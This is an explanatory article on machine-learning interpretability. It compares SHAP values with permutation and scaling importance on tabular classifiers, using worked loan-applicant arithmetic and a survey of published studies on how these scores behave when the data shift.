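# Why SHAP and perturbation-based feature importance can disagree when the data shift

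## Two ways to measure which features a classifier uses

Feature importance scores measure how much a trained model's behaviour depends on each of its inputs. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) calculates them by dividing each prediction among the inputs with a formula from game theory. Perturbation-based methods alter one input in the evaluation data, run the model again, and record how much its output or accuracy changes. The two sets of scores can conflict. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Dineen, Kridel and colleagues, 2024) computed both for models that sort iris flowers into three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts under the petals). Sepal length got a negligible SHAP score but looked influential when the researchers multiplied the test measurements by constants, most clearly in a small neural network.

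A lender may have to tell a rejected applicant which factors counted most in the decision. If two reasonable methods give different lists, the lender needs to know why.

### The model, the data and the score

A tabular classifier is a model that assigns a class to a row of named features. In lending, a row is one application, the features might be income and existing debt, and the classes are "will default" and "will repay". The true class of a row is its label. Developers fit the model to training data, whose labels they know, then check it on test data they didn't use for fitting.

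Most such classifiers output a probability and turn it into a class with a cut-off, often 0.5. Accuracy is the share of rows assigned to the right class. Loss is a penalty that also depends on how far the predicted probability is from the outcome. Squared loss is the square of that gap, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. If an applicant defaults and the cut-off is 0.5, predictions of 0.55 and 0.95 are both correct, but their squared losses are about 0.20 and 0.0025. An importance score based on accuracy is therefore unaffected by changes in probability that don't cross the cut-off.

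The invented lender below has four applicants, one for each combination of income and debt. They serve for all the arithmetic in this section.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Predicted probability of default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | high | 0.60 | defaulted |
| B | low | low | 0.20 | repaid |
| C | high | high | 0.10 | repaid |
| D | high | low | 0.10 | repaid |

### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

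Lloyd Shapley devised the formula behind SHAP in the early 1950s as a way to split a group's winnings among members who had contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treated the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings.

The calculation needs a stand-in for "the prediction without this feature", because most models cannot run on a row with gaps. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in S keep the applicant's own values and the rest take values from background data, a collection of reference rows that usually comes from the training set. With M features in all, the SHAP value of feature i is

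φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The sum equals the change in the average prediction when feature i is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. The weight w(S) is the fraction of these orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

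For applicant A, we use the four rows of the table as background data. With no features fixed, v is the average of all four predictions, 0.25. If we fix A's low income and take the debt from each background row, the prediction is 0.60 for two rows and 0.20 for the other two, so v is 0.40. If we fix A's high debt and take the income from each row, the prediction is 0.60 for two rows and 0.10 for the other two, so v is 0.35. With both features fixed, v is A's actual prediction, 0.60.

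Income and debt can be added in either order. If income comes first, it raises the average prediction from 0.25 to 0.40, a contribution of 0.15, and debt adds the remaining 0.20. If debt comes first, it contributes 0.10 and income 0.25. Averaging over the two orders gives income a SHAP value of 0.20 and debt 0.15. These sum to 0.35, the difference between A's prediction of 0.60 and the average prediction of 0.25.

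The values always add up in this way, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature gets no credit, and that a feature's value never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect (consistency). They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only the Shapley formula meets all three requirements. The proof takes the rule for filling in missing features as given, and a different rule gives different numbers from the same formula.

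There is also some evidence that people find the split natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small decision tree in which having both a fever and a cough raised a disease risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is also the SHAP answer. However, a two-symptom tree is a very easy case, and the theorem is the better argument.

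The explanation so far covers one prediction. SHAP importance scores a feature across a whole dataset by averaging the feature's absolute SHAP values over a set of rows. This averaging appears in the 2018 paper, while the 2017 paper explains individual predictions. The calculation for the four applicants is as follows.

| Applicant | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt | Prediction minus average |
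|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| C | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| D | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Average absolute value | 0.15 | 0.10 | |

Without the absolute values, both columns would average exactly zero, and the model would seem to use neither feature. Even with them, the average hides differences between applicants. Debt moves the prediction by 0.15 for the two low-income applicants and by only 0.05 for the other two, so its importance of 0.10 doesn't match its effect in either pair. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) treats the average absolute value over all training rows as the status quo, and warns that relying too heavily on averages may be a particular problem when the explanation is used to check fairness.

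### Permutation importance: shuffling a column

The best-known form of perturbation-based importance needs no game theory. Take a trained model and a set of labelled rows, shuffle one feature's values among the rows, leave everything else where it is, and measure how much the error rises. That rise is the feature's permutation importance. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the general form for methods that perturb one feature at a time:

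importance of feature j = expected loss with feature j perturbed − expected loss on the original rows

Shuffling only reorders the values in a feature's column, so it preserves the feature's overall distribution but breaks the link between each value and the rest of its row, including the label.

Breiman introduced the procedure in 2001 in *Random Forests*, which applied it to ensembles of decision trees. For each tree, Breiman shuffled the values of each variable among the rows the tree had not trained on, and reported the percentage rise in misclassification. One dataset held the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and the task was to tell Republicans from Democrats. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest trained on that issue alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

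Permutation importance measures how much an existing model relies on a feature, which can differ from how much the feature would help a new model. In Breiman's diabetes data, shuffling ranked variable 2 first and variable 8 second. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, because the two variables carried some of the same information. Adding variable 6, which ranked below variable 8, lowered it to 26.4%.

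We shuffle each column once across the four loan applicants. The income shuffle gives A and B high incomes and C and D low ones. The debt shuffle swaps debts between A and B and between C and D.

| Applicant | Outcome | Original prediction | With income shuffled | With debt shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | defaulted | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | repaid | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | repaid | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
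| D | repaid | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average squared loss | | 0.055 | 0.305 | 0.255 |
| Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The ranking of income and debt by permutation importance depends on which score the analyst picks. Income has an importance of 0.25 and debt 0.20 under squared loss, but they tie under accuracy, even though the model and the shuffles are the same.

The score also depends on which shuffle is drawn. If a shuffle only swapped the incomes of A and B, which are both low, the loss would not change and income would score zero. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, remove this randomness by pairing every row with the feature value of every other row and averaging the loss over all the pairs. For the four applicants, the loss rises by 0.167 when income is scrambled and by 0.133 when debt is. Fisher and colleagues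 usually report a ratio of losses instead of a difference, so 1 means no reliance on the feature and 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. Here the ratios are about 4.0 for income and 3.4 for debt.

A model can overfit its training rows, which inflates scores based on its performance. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of the mlr3book handbook for machine learning in R, recommends computing permutation importance on independent test data, but notes that the choice of rows matters less for Shapley values. However, Fisher and colleagues prove that the training rows can suffice for permutation importance if the sample is large enough and the class of models is simple enough.

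In this small case, SHAP and permutation importance both rank income first. SHAP scores are in units of probability and permutation scores are in units of squared loss, so a fair comparison uses each feature's importance share, which is its importance divided by the total over all features. Income's share is 60% under SHAP and 56% under all-pairs permutation. Lundberg and colleagues found similar agreement in a variant of their fever-and-cough tree that gave extra weight to cough. Of four dataset-wide measures, only SHAP importance and permutation importance ranked cough first. However, their labels matched the model's predictions exactly, which does not happen with real borrowers.

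### What it means for the data to shift

A model keeps making predictions after the process that generated its training data has changed. Statisticians describe such changes by splitting the joint distribution of features x and labels y into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x). Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the features, while P(y given x) stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), the relationship between the features and the label.

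*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives lending examples of covariate shift and concept shift. In the covariate shift example, wages rise as the economy grows, and a model that judges applicants by income slowly goes out of date. In the concept shift example, the economy or the lender's loan policy changes suddenly, so that people with the same income and debt as last year's borrowers default at a different rate.

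The wage example is covariate shift only if people earning a given sum are exactly as likely to repay as before. If prices have risen along with wages, that sum leaves a borrower less to spare, and the relation between income and repayment has changed too.

Real data tend to mix the two. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tracks monthly credit records of one million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020. The label records whether a person will fall 30 days behind on a debt payment within the next three months. Covariate shift grew from the start. After February 2020, the gap between total shift and covariate shift widened because the label's distribution and its relation to the features had begun to change more. The pandemic is the likely cause, though the analysis does not establish that.

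Covariate shift and concept shift are sometimes hard to tell apart. To detect concept shift, an analyst has to compare old and new outcomes for similar rows. If no one in the old data resembles the new applicants, this comparison is impossible, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is then not well defined.

### Both methods run the model on altered rows

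SHAP and perturbation methods both run the model on altered inputs. To find the SHAP value of A's low income, for example, the calculation ran the model on A's income combined with other people's debts. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places SHAP and permutation tests in a family of 26 methods that simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, what they observe about the model, and how they combine the results into a score. Test scaling, which multiplies a feature's test values by a constant as in the iris comparison, does not remove the feature, but it is still useful to compare it with the other methods in the same way.

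| Measure | What the analyst alters | Reference for the comparison | What the analyst measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance | every combination of features, for one row at a time | background data, usually training rows | the prediction |
| Permutation importance | one feature, across all evaluated rows | the other evaluated rows | loss or accuracy, using the true labels |
| Test scaling | one feature, across all test rows | the same rows before scaling | output or accuracy (accuracy for the irises) |

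Data shift affects the last two columns. If the applicants change, SHAP with the old background data still compares them with the people in the training set, while shuffling compares the new applicants only with one another. Ewald and colleagues point out that SHAP values depend only on the prediction function, not the true outcomes. A recession that changed who defaults but not who applies would therefore leave an existing model's SHAP importance unchanged, though its permutation importance could change considerably.

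## Computing SHAP importance, and the choices that change it

The SHAP values for the four loan applicants depended on choices about how to treat absent features, which background data and output scale to use, and which rows to average over. Changing any of these choices can change the feature ranking, even for the same model.

### Filling in absent features

Let x be the row to explain, f the model, S the set of known features and R the set of absent ones. Three rules for computing v(S) are common.

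| Version | Value function v(S) | Source of the absent values |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | average of f(x_S, X_R) | background rows, whatever the known values are |
| Conditional SHAP | average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S | rows that share the known values |
| Path-dependent SHAP | weighted average of the tree's leaves | the tree's own counts of training rows |

Path-dependent SHAP works only for models made of decision trees. A tree splits the rows on one feature at a time until each row reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. To find v(S), the algorithm starts at the top of the tree and, at each split on a known feature, follows the branch that x would take. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training rows that went each way.

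The three rules agree when features are independent, as they were in the four-row table. Suppose instead that the lender trained its model on 100 people: 40 with low income and high debt, 10 with low income and low debt, 10 with high income and high debt, and 40 with high income and low debt. The predictions for these groups are still 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so the average prediction is 0.31.

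Applicant A has a low income and high debt. If only the income is revealed, interventional SHAP draws the debt from all 100 people, half of whom have high debt, so v is 0.40. Conditional SHAP draws it from the 50 people with low incomes, 40 of whom have high debt, so v is 0.52. A tree that splits on income first also gives 0.52, because the algorithm is already in the low-income branch when it reaches the debt split. If only the debt is revealed, the algorithm reaches the same tree's income split first, so it averages over the incomes of all 100 people and gives 0.35. Interventional SHAP also gives 0.35, but conditional SHAP gives 0.50.

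| Version | SHAP value of A's income | SHAP value of A's debt |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.170 | 0.120 |
| Conditional | 0.155 | 0.135 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on income first | 0.230 | 0.060 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on debt first | 0.095 | 0.195 |

Every row adds up to 0.29, the gap between A's prediction and the average. The two trees make the same prediction for every possible applicant, yet path-dependent SHAP ranks income first for one and debt first for the other. The method's ranking depends on the tree's structure as well as its predictions.

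Path-dependent SHAP is attractive because it is fast. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presented it as an exact method, free of sampling noise and several orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose methods on moderate-sized models. The paper also reported that the method gives features equal credit regardless of their depth in the tree, and showed this on trees for "all of these conditions must hold" rules. The loan example shows that this doesn't extend to every tree with correlated features. The population the method describes is also hard to identify. Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg about it, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) reports his answer that the features are assumed to follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

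Analysts can pick interventional or path-dependent SHAP without noticing. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default for tree models since version 0.47 is interventional if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with the conditional value function. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, approximated it by treating the features as independent, which in practice gives the interventional version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that this approximation was the right quantity to compute and that trying to "improve" it was a mistake.

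They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, and that changing one input leaves the others unchanged, even if the corresponding quantities move together in the outside world. In their example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two yes/no features are always equal. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Interventional SHAP credits all 0.5 to x₁. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores x₂, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

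Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. They also found that computing the conditional averages directly from training data can give all the features equal credit, whatever the model does. This happens when a row shares no feature values with any other row, which is common with continuous measurements, because any one value then identifies the row. Analysts can match on nearby values instead, but the result then depends on how close the values must be.

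The case for conditional SHAP is that credit for an unused feature can be informative. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using a linear model that left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with features the model did use. A lender that has removed a protected characteristic might want this warning that other features are standing in for it. But the score does not prove that the model received the characteristic as an input.

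Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model, while a scientist looking for causes of a disease needs one that is true to the data. They tested both cases. For the loans, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and set each applicant's features to their average values, one at a time, in order of SHAP value. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

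This result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average in the background data. That is exactly how far the model's output falls when the applicant's value moves to the average. The test therefore confirms that interventional SHAP describes the model, but says less about what helps applicants, who can't move their age to the average.

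For the scientific case, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did, but interventional SHAP did about as well when they switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing conditional SHAP took six hours. Even when the data matter more than the model, changing the model may be easier than computing conditional SHAP.

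Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, are less convinced that each version has its own use, and call the choice a catch-22. Conditional SHAP requires estimating how the features relate for every possible subset, and its results depend on which columns the analyst chooses to explain. In the example with two identical features, adding a third copy would cut the credit of x₁ from 0.25 to about 0.17 without changing the predictions. Interventional SHAP avoids both problems but runs the model on rows that could never occur. In a loan example from *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), one such row was a 35-year-old in the "older" life stage, and excluding impossible rows made age the top-ranked feature instead of life stage.

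User studies haven't settled which version of SHAP is right either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None reliably made the reviewers more accurate. Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, so reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to which version is right.

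Interventional SHAP is the better choice for a comparison with ordinary permutation importance. Both methods break the dependence between features, so the comparison does not also involve two different rules for handling correlation.

### An attrition model ranked three ways

*A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, by Wang, Mao and colleagues at Amazon, shows the size of this effect on a public IBM dataset of 1,470 employees. The task was to predict who would leave. Splitting each categorical feature into yes/no columns gave 52 features. They trained an ensemble of boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, and ranked the features by permutation importance and by two versions of SHAP.

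| Feature | Permutation | Interventional SHAP | Path-dependent SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvironmentSatisfaction | 2nd | 3rd | 27th |
| OverTime_No | 1st | 6th | 5th |
| Age | 8th | 2nd | 6th |
| MonthlyIncome | below 10th | 1st | below 10th |
| PerformanceRating | below 10th | below 10th | 1st |

EnvironmentSatisfaction, an employee's rating of the workplace, falls from 3rd to 27th in the SHAP ranking when only a SHAP setting changes. The two versions of SHAP share only two of their top ten features, Age and OverTime_No. A finding that "SHAP and permutation importance disagree" therefore means little unless we know which version of SHAP was used.

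Wang and colleagues treat the permutation ranking as the ground truth and recommend the SHAP version that comes closer to it, here interventional SHAP. The margin is small, since the permutation top ten shares four features with interventional SHAP and three with path-dependent SHAP.

The permutation ranking may also be unreliable. Its tenth feature is EmployeeNumber, which looks like an arbitrary identifier. The held-out fifth of the data has only 294 rows, so one changed classification moves accuracy by a third of a percentage point, and small differences in rank may be noise. Wang and colleagues say in one place that the scores come from the held-out rows and in another that they come from the entire dataset. If training rows were included, overfitting could inflate some of the scores. MonthlyIncome, which ranks first by interventional SHAP, has a 0.95 correlation with JobLevel. Shuffling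 MonthlyIncome alone leaves JobLevel intact, which may be why accuracy fell too little to put MonthlyIncome in the top ten.

Their explanation for the low rank of EnvironmentSatisfaction is also weak. They suggest that path-dependent SHAP shifted its credit to correlated job roles that the trees use at later splits. But the correlations they report between these roles and low satisfaction are close to zero, between 0.011 and 0.013. An early split also doesn't always lose credit to a later one, since the early split in the loan example gained credit.

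SHAP and permutation importance measure different things, so neither can be used to check whether the other is correct. If an analyst picks the SHAP version that best matches the permutation ranking, the match is not independent evidence for either.

### Choosing the background data

Interventional SHAP values depend on the background rows used to compute them. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income lowers the model's output by 0.05, and an applicant earns $30,000. The SHAP value of income is +0.5 if the background average is $40,000 and +1.0 if it is $50,000. Both values are exact, but they compare the applicant with different populations, so sampling more rows from the first population only brings the estimate closer to 0.5.

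Analysts usually use training rows as the background, which keeps the reference fixed and makes SHAP values from different months comparable. Recent applicants from deployment are a better reference for explaining why a person's score is unusual today, but that reference moves whenever the applicants change. The choice makes little difference while the two populations are alike, but the results can diverge after a shift. A third option, a background of only approved applicants, suits someone who has been refused a loan. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included a version of this kind, which selects background rows by the model's output. It concentrated the credit on fewer features than any other version, but reviewers tended to find it confusing.

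The number of background rows also affects the results. The SHAP library's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows for tree models, and running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Random samples make the results vary from run to run, so some analysts use k-means, an algorithm that replaces the rows with a smaller number of cluster averages. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, show that these more stable results can differ from those based on the full data. On a credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers, they compared explanations that used 100 background points with explanations that used the full training set. For a decision tree, k-means changed the top three features by more than their randomised benchmark in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. Hwang and colleagues stress that this is not simply an error, because a compressed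 background has its own correct SHAP values. However, those values describe a different population, so they don't suit an analyst who wants to describe the training population.

Cluster averages are also a problem for categorical features. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used 40 real rows from a census dataset instead, because averaging the numeric codes for occupations would have produced values that match no occupation.

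Ordinary data preparation can also change the background. Patel trained a random forest to predict income, then, without retraining it, replaced each person's age with a representative value for an age band. For Kernel SHAP, Patel proves that this is the same as keeping the original model and banding the ages of both the person and the background rows. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class, but their SHAP value for age changed by more than almost all of the differences between repeated runs. The ranking of the features hardly changed.

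Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, object to using any population-wide reference. They simulated three groups of patients, A, B and C, with two measurements, X₁ and X₂. In the first dataset, the outcome in every group was X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the second, they changed only group C's formula, to X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂. For the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, SHAP gave X₂ a positive value in the first dataset and a negative value in the second, and the value of X₁ rose.

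Gajewski and colleagues trained a new neural network on each dataset, so the networks might have differed near the patient as well. To rule this out, they repeated the test with the true formulas in place of the networks and got similar results. The experiment shows that SHAP values at one point can depend on how a model behaves far from that point, because the calculation combines the patient's measurements with those of people in other groups. It does not show what happens when the data shift but the model stays fixed, because both the networks and the formulas changed between the datasets.

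Gajewski and colleagues call this dependence an inherent flaw. That criticism is fair if the question is which measurement would matter most after a small change, but it is too strong if the question is why a patient's prediction differs from the average, because the average prediction has changed. Their alternative, VARSHAP, adds random noise around the patient and credits each feature with how much knowing its value reduces the variance of the output. Its results were more stable in this test. However, the amount of noise added to each feature is proportional to that feature's variance in the training data, so VARSHAP still depends partly on the population.

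### Probability or log-odds

Many classifiers first calculate log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert them to a probability p. SHAP can explain either. Log-odds suit a logistic regression, where each feature adds an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. Probabilities are easier to explain to an applicant and closer to the decision.

Computing SHAP values in log-odds rather than probabilities can change the ranking. A feature that raises a borrower's risk from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds but less than one percentage point to the probability. A feature that raises another borrower's risk from 40% to 60% adds only 0.8 to the log-odds but 20 points to the probability. On the log-odds scale, a feature that separates very safe borrowers from fairly safe ones can therefore outrank one that decides borderline cases. The first change would barely affect permutation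 importance based on accuracy or squared loss, so SHAP values in probabilities make for a fairer comparison.

The default scale of SHAP values depends on the model. According to the SHAP library's documentation, tree models from the boosting packages XGBoost and LightGBM give SHAP values in log-odds, while a scikit-learn random forest gives them in probabilities. For tree models, the library's probability option also requires interventional SHAP. An analyst who switches an XGBoost model from the path-dependent default to interventional SHAP in probabilities therefore changes both the method and the scale, and can't tell which change moved the ranking. Another option explains each row's loss instead of its prediction, which requires the true labels and brings SHAP closer to what permutation importance measures.

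### Averaging over rows

The rows whose absolute SHAP values are averaged can differ from the background rows. In a linear model, the SHAP importance of feature i is |βᵢ| times the average of |xᵢ − μᵢ|, where xᵢ is the feature's value in each evaluated row and μᵢ is its mean in the background rows. An analyst should report both sets of rows because both affect the result.

The average hides differences between applicants. A feature that moves the prediction by 0.5 for one applicant in a hundred, and not at all for the rest, gets the same importance as a feature that moves every applicant's prediction by 0.005. Lundberg and colleagues recommend also looking at the individual values. Doing so helped them find uncommon but severe risk factors for death.

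To save time, Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest sample of employees that would give a stable ranking. With 100 rows or more, interventional SHAP and permutation importance always shared 15 of their top 20 features (75%), so the team concluded that 100 rows were enough. But the 15 shared features could differ from sample to sample, or change order. Comparing the SHAP rankings from different samples would have tested stability more directly.

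In the attrition data, the categorical feature job role became several yes/no columns. Each column gets its own rank, so a feature that matters as a whole can appear as several middling ones. Analysts can add up the SHAP values of these columns within each row before taking absolute values. The total can still differ from the result of treating job role as a single feature, as Patel did with occupation, because the Shapley formula depends on the number of features. For a like-for-like comparison with permutation importance, analysts should then shuffle all the job-role columns together.

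## Perturbing the test data, and the problem of unrealistic rows

An analyst who perturbs a feature must choose how to change it, what to measure, which rows to use and how many times to repeat the calculation. Each choice can change the feature ranking. Most ways of perturbing a feature also create rows unlike any in the training data, and the model's predictions for those rows can dominate the importance score.

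### Ways to change a feature

| Perturbation | New value | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | the value from another row, picked at random | the feature's overall distribution |
| Conditional shuffling | a value that fits the row's other features | the feature's distribution and its relation to the other features |
| Adding noise | the old value plus a random amount | the approximate value, if the noise is small |
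| Scaling | the old value times a constant | the order of the rows, if the constant is positive |

Suppose a linear model gives the feature x a coefficient β, and the analyst measures squared loss. Shuffling x raises the average loss by about 2β² times the variance of x, so a feature's score depends on both the size of its coefficient and its spread. Adding independent noise with variance σ² raises the loss by β²σ², whatever the spread of x. The analyst should therefore scale the noise to each feature's spread, or the ranking will depend on the units.

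Multiplying x by a constant c changes each prediction by β(c − 1)x. The change depends on how far x is from zero, and for many features the zero point is arbitrary. Multiplying 20°C by 1.5 gives 30°C, a rise of 10°C. The same temperature is 68°F, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives 102°F, or about 39°C, a rise of about 19°C. Two linear models that make identical predictions, one from Celsius and one from Fahrenheit, would therefore give temperature very different scores under test scaling.

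Changing kilometres to miles doesn't alter the effect of multiplying a feature by 1.5, because both scales have the same zero. Standardising the feature does, because it moves zero to the feature's average. Multiplying by 1.5 then spreads the values out around that average and leaves a row with the average value unchanged. Shuffling avoids the problem because it only reuses existing values.

Scaling makes most sense for features with a natural zero, such as income or length, where it can represent a general pay rise or a faulty ruler. Even then, the result depends on the type of model. If a decision tree's highest split on income is at $60,000, raising an income from $70,000 to $700,000 does not change the tree's prediction, while a linear model's prediction would keep changing as income rises.

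### What to measure, on which rows, and how often

After perturbing a feature, the analyst can measure the change in the model's output or in its loss. Measuring output requires no labels and detects any effect on the predictions, but doesn't show whether they got better or worse. Loss-based importance can be near zero even when many predictions change, because the changes in loss can cancel out. For example, if a model has learned a meaningless pattern in one feature, shuffling that feature may correct as many test predictions as it spoils. SHAP importance also measures output, so comparing it with output-based perturbation removes one difference between the methods.

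*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for loss-based importance measures and distinguishes a feature's importance to one fixed model from its importance to a learning algorithm. Measuring importance to an algorithm requires retraining on several samples of the data. An analyst comparing permutation importance with the SHAP values of a deployed classifier should keep that classifier fixed, or the comparison will involve different models.

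Held-out rows from the original population show how the model uses a feature under the conditions it was built for. Recent deployment rows show how it uses the feature now, but their labels may arrive late. If a lender defines default as a missed payment within three months, the lender must wait three months to compute the model's loss, though it can measure changes in the model's output immediately.

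Shuffling is random, so analysts usually average over several repeats. In one of Burk and colleagues' examples, three shuffles of the same column raised the mean squared error from 0.07 to 6.50, 6.46 and 6.68. Averaging reduces only the variation due to shuffling. The repeats all use the same test rows, so they don't measure how much the score would change with a different test set. Scaling a column by a fixed constant gives the same result every time, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

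### Old labels on altered features

Perturbing a feature while keeping the original labels also changes the relation between features and labels. In the four-applicant example, A (low income, high debt) defaulted and C (high income, high debt) repaid. The income shuffle reversed this pattern by changing their incomes but not their outcomes.

Pure covariate shift would keep that pattern and change only how common each kind of applicant is. If the number of applicants like A tripled and they all defaulted, the model's accuracy would stay at 100%, whereas shuffling income cut it to 50%.

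A drop in accuracy after shuffling or scaling therefore estimates the effect of corrupted inputs, not of covariate shift. The applicants and their outcomes stay the same, but the model receives the wrong income. This can happen in practice, for example if a form starts recording monthly income in a field meant for annual income, and keeping the old labels is then correct. To simulate covariate shift, an analyst could instead give more weight to the kinds of applicant expected to become more common, provided the test data include enough of them.

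### How shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) argue in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* against shuffling features that depend on one another. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate.

A similar problem arises when one feature is computed from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a density feature that is the logarithm of an image's brightness divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling density alone produces rows that don't fit this formula. In lending, shuffling income but not the debt-to-income ratio would create the same kind of mismatch.

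To measure the effect, Hooker and colleagues simulated data from a model with ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Every feature was uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so the coefficients give the correct order of importance for a linear model. All features were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation the researchers could vary. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 rows, computed permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations.

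With no correlation, all three types of model ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation parameter of 0.9, the linear regressions still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, even though all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉, which has a larger coefficient. In a further test with weaker effects for x₁ and x₂, more data removed the inflation in their importance when the correlation was mild, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

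A simpler simulation shows why this happens in forests. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with it, so nearly all the training rows had two low values or two high ones. A tree can lower its error by splitting on either feature, because x₂ helps to predict x₁. Its leaves also cover combinations that are rare or absent in the training data, such as low x₁ with high x₂. For that combination, some trees predict the average outcome of rows where both features are low, and others predict the average of rows where both are high. The forest's prediction falls in between. Raising x₂ therefore changes the prediction, so x₂ is assigned some importance even though it has no effect on the outcome.

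The neural networks failed in another way. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them and found that their predictions varied much more away from the data than close to it. Shuffling moves rows into those areas, which inflates the importance scores. The linear regressions did well because they extend the same straight line everywhere, and the true relationship in this simulation was a straight line.

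The strength of this argument depends on what the score is for. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the process that generated the data, which they distinguish from auditing a fixed model. If a forest responds to x₂ in a region with no data, the score isn't wrong to reflect that response, even though current applicants never trigger it.

If a data shift makes income and debt less closely related, combinations that were once rare become more common, and the model's behaviour on them starts to matter. Ordinary shuffling then works as a rough stress test, but an extreme one, because it removes the relation between the features entirely.

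### A shuffle that respects the other features

The alternative is to replace a feature only with values that are plausible given the rest of the row. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give a method for this and explain what the resulting score measures. They use the total index, a quantity from the study of computer simulations. The total index of feature j is the variance in the output that remains, on average, once all the other features are fixed:

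τⱼ = ½ × average of (g(x′ⱼ, other features) − g(xⱼ, other features))²

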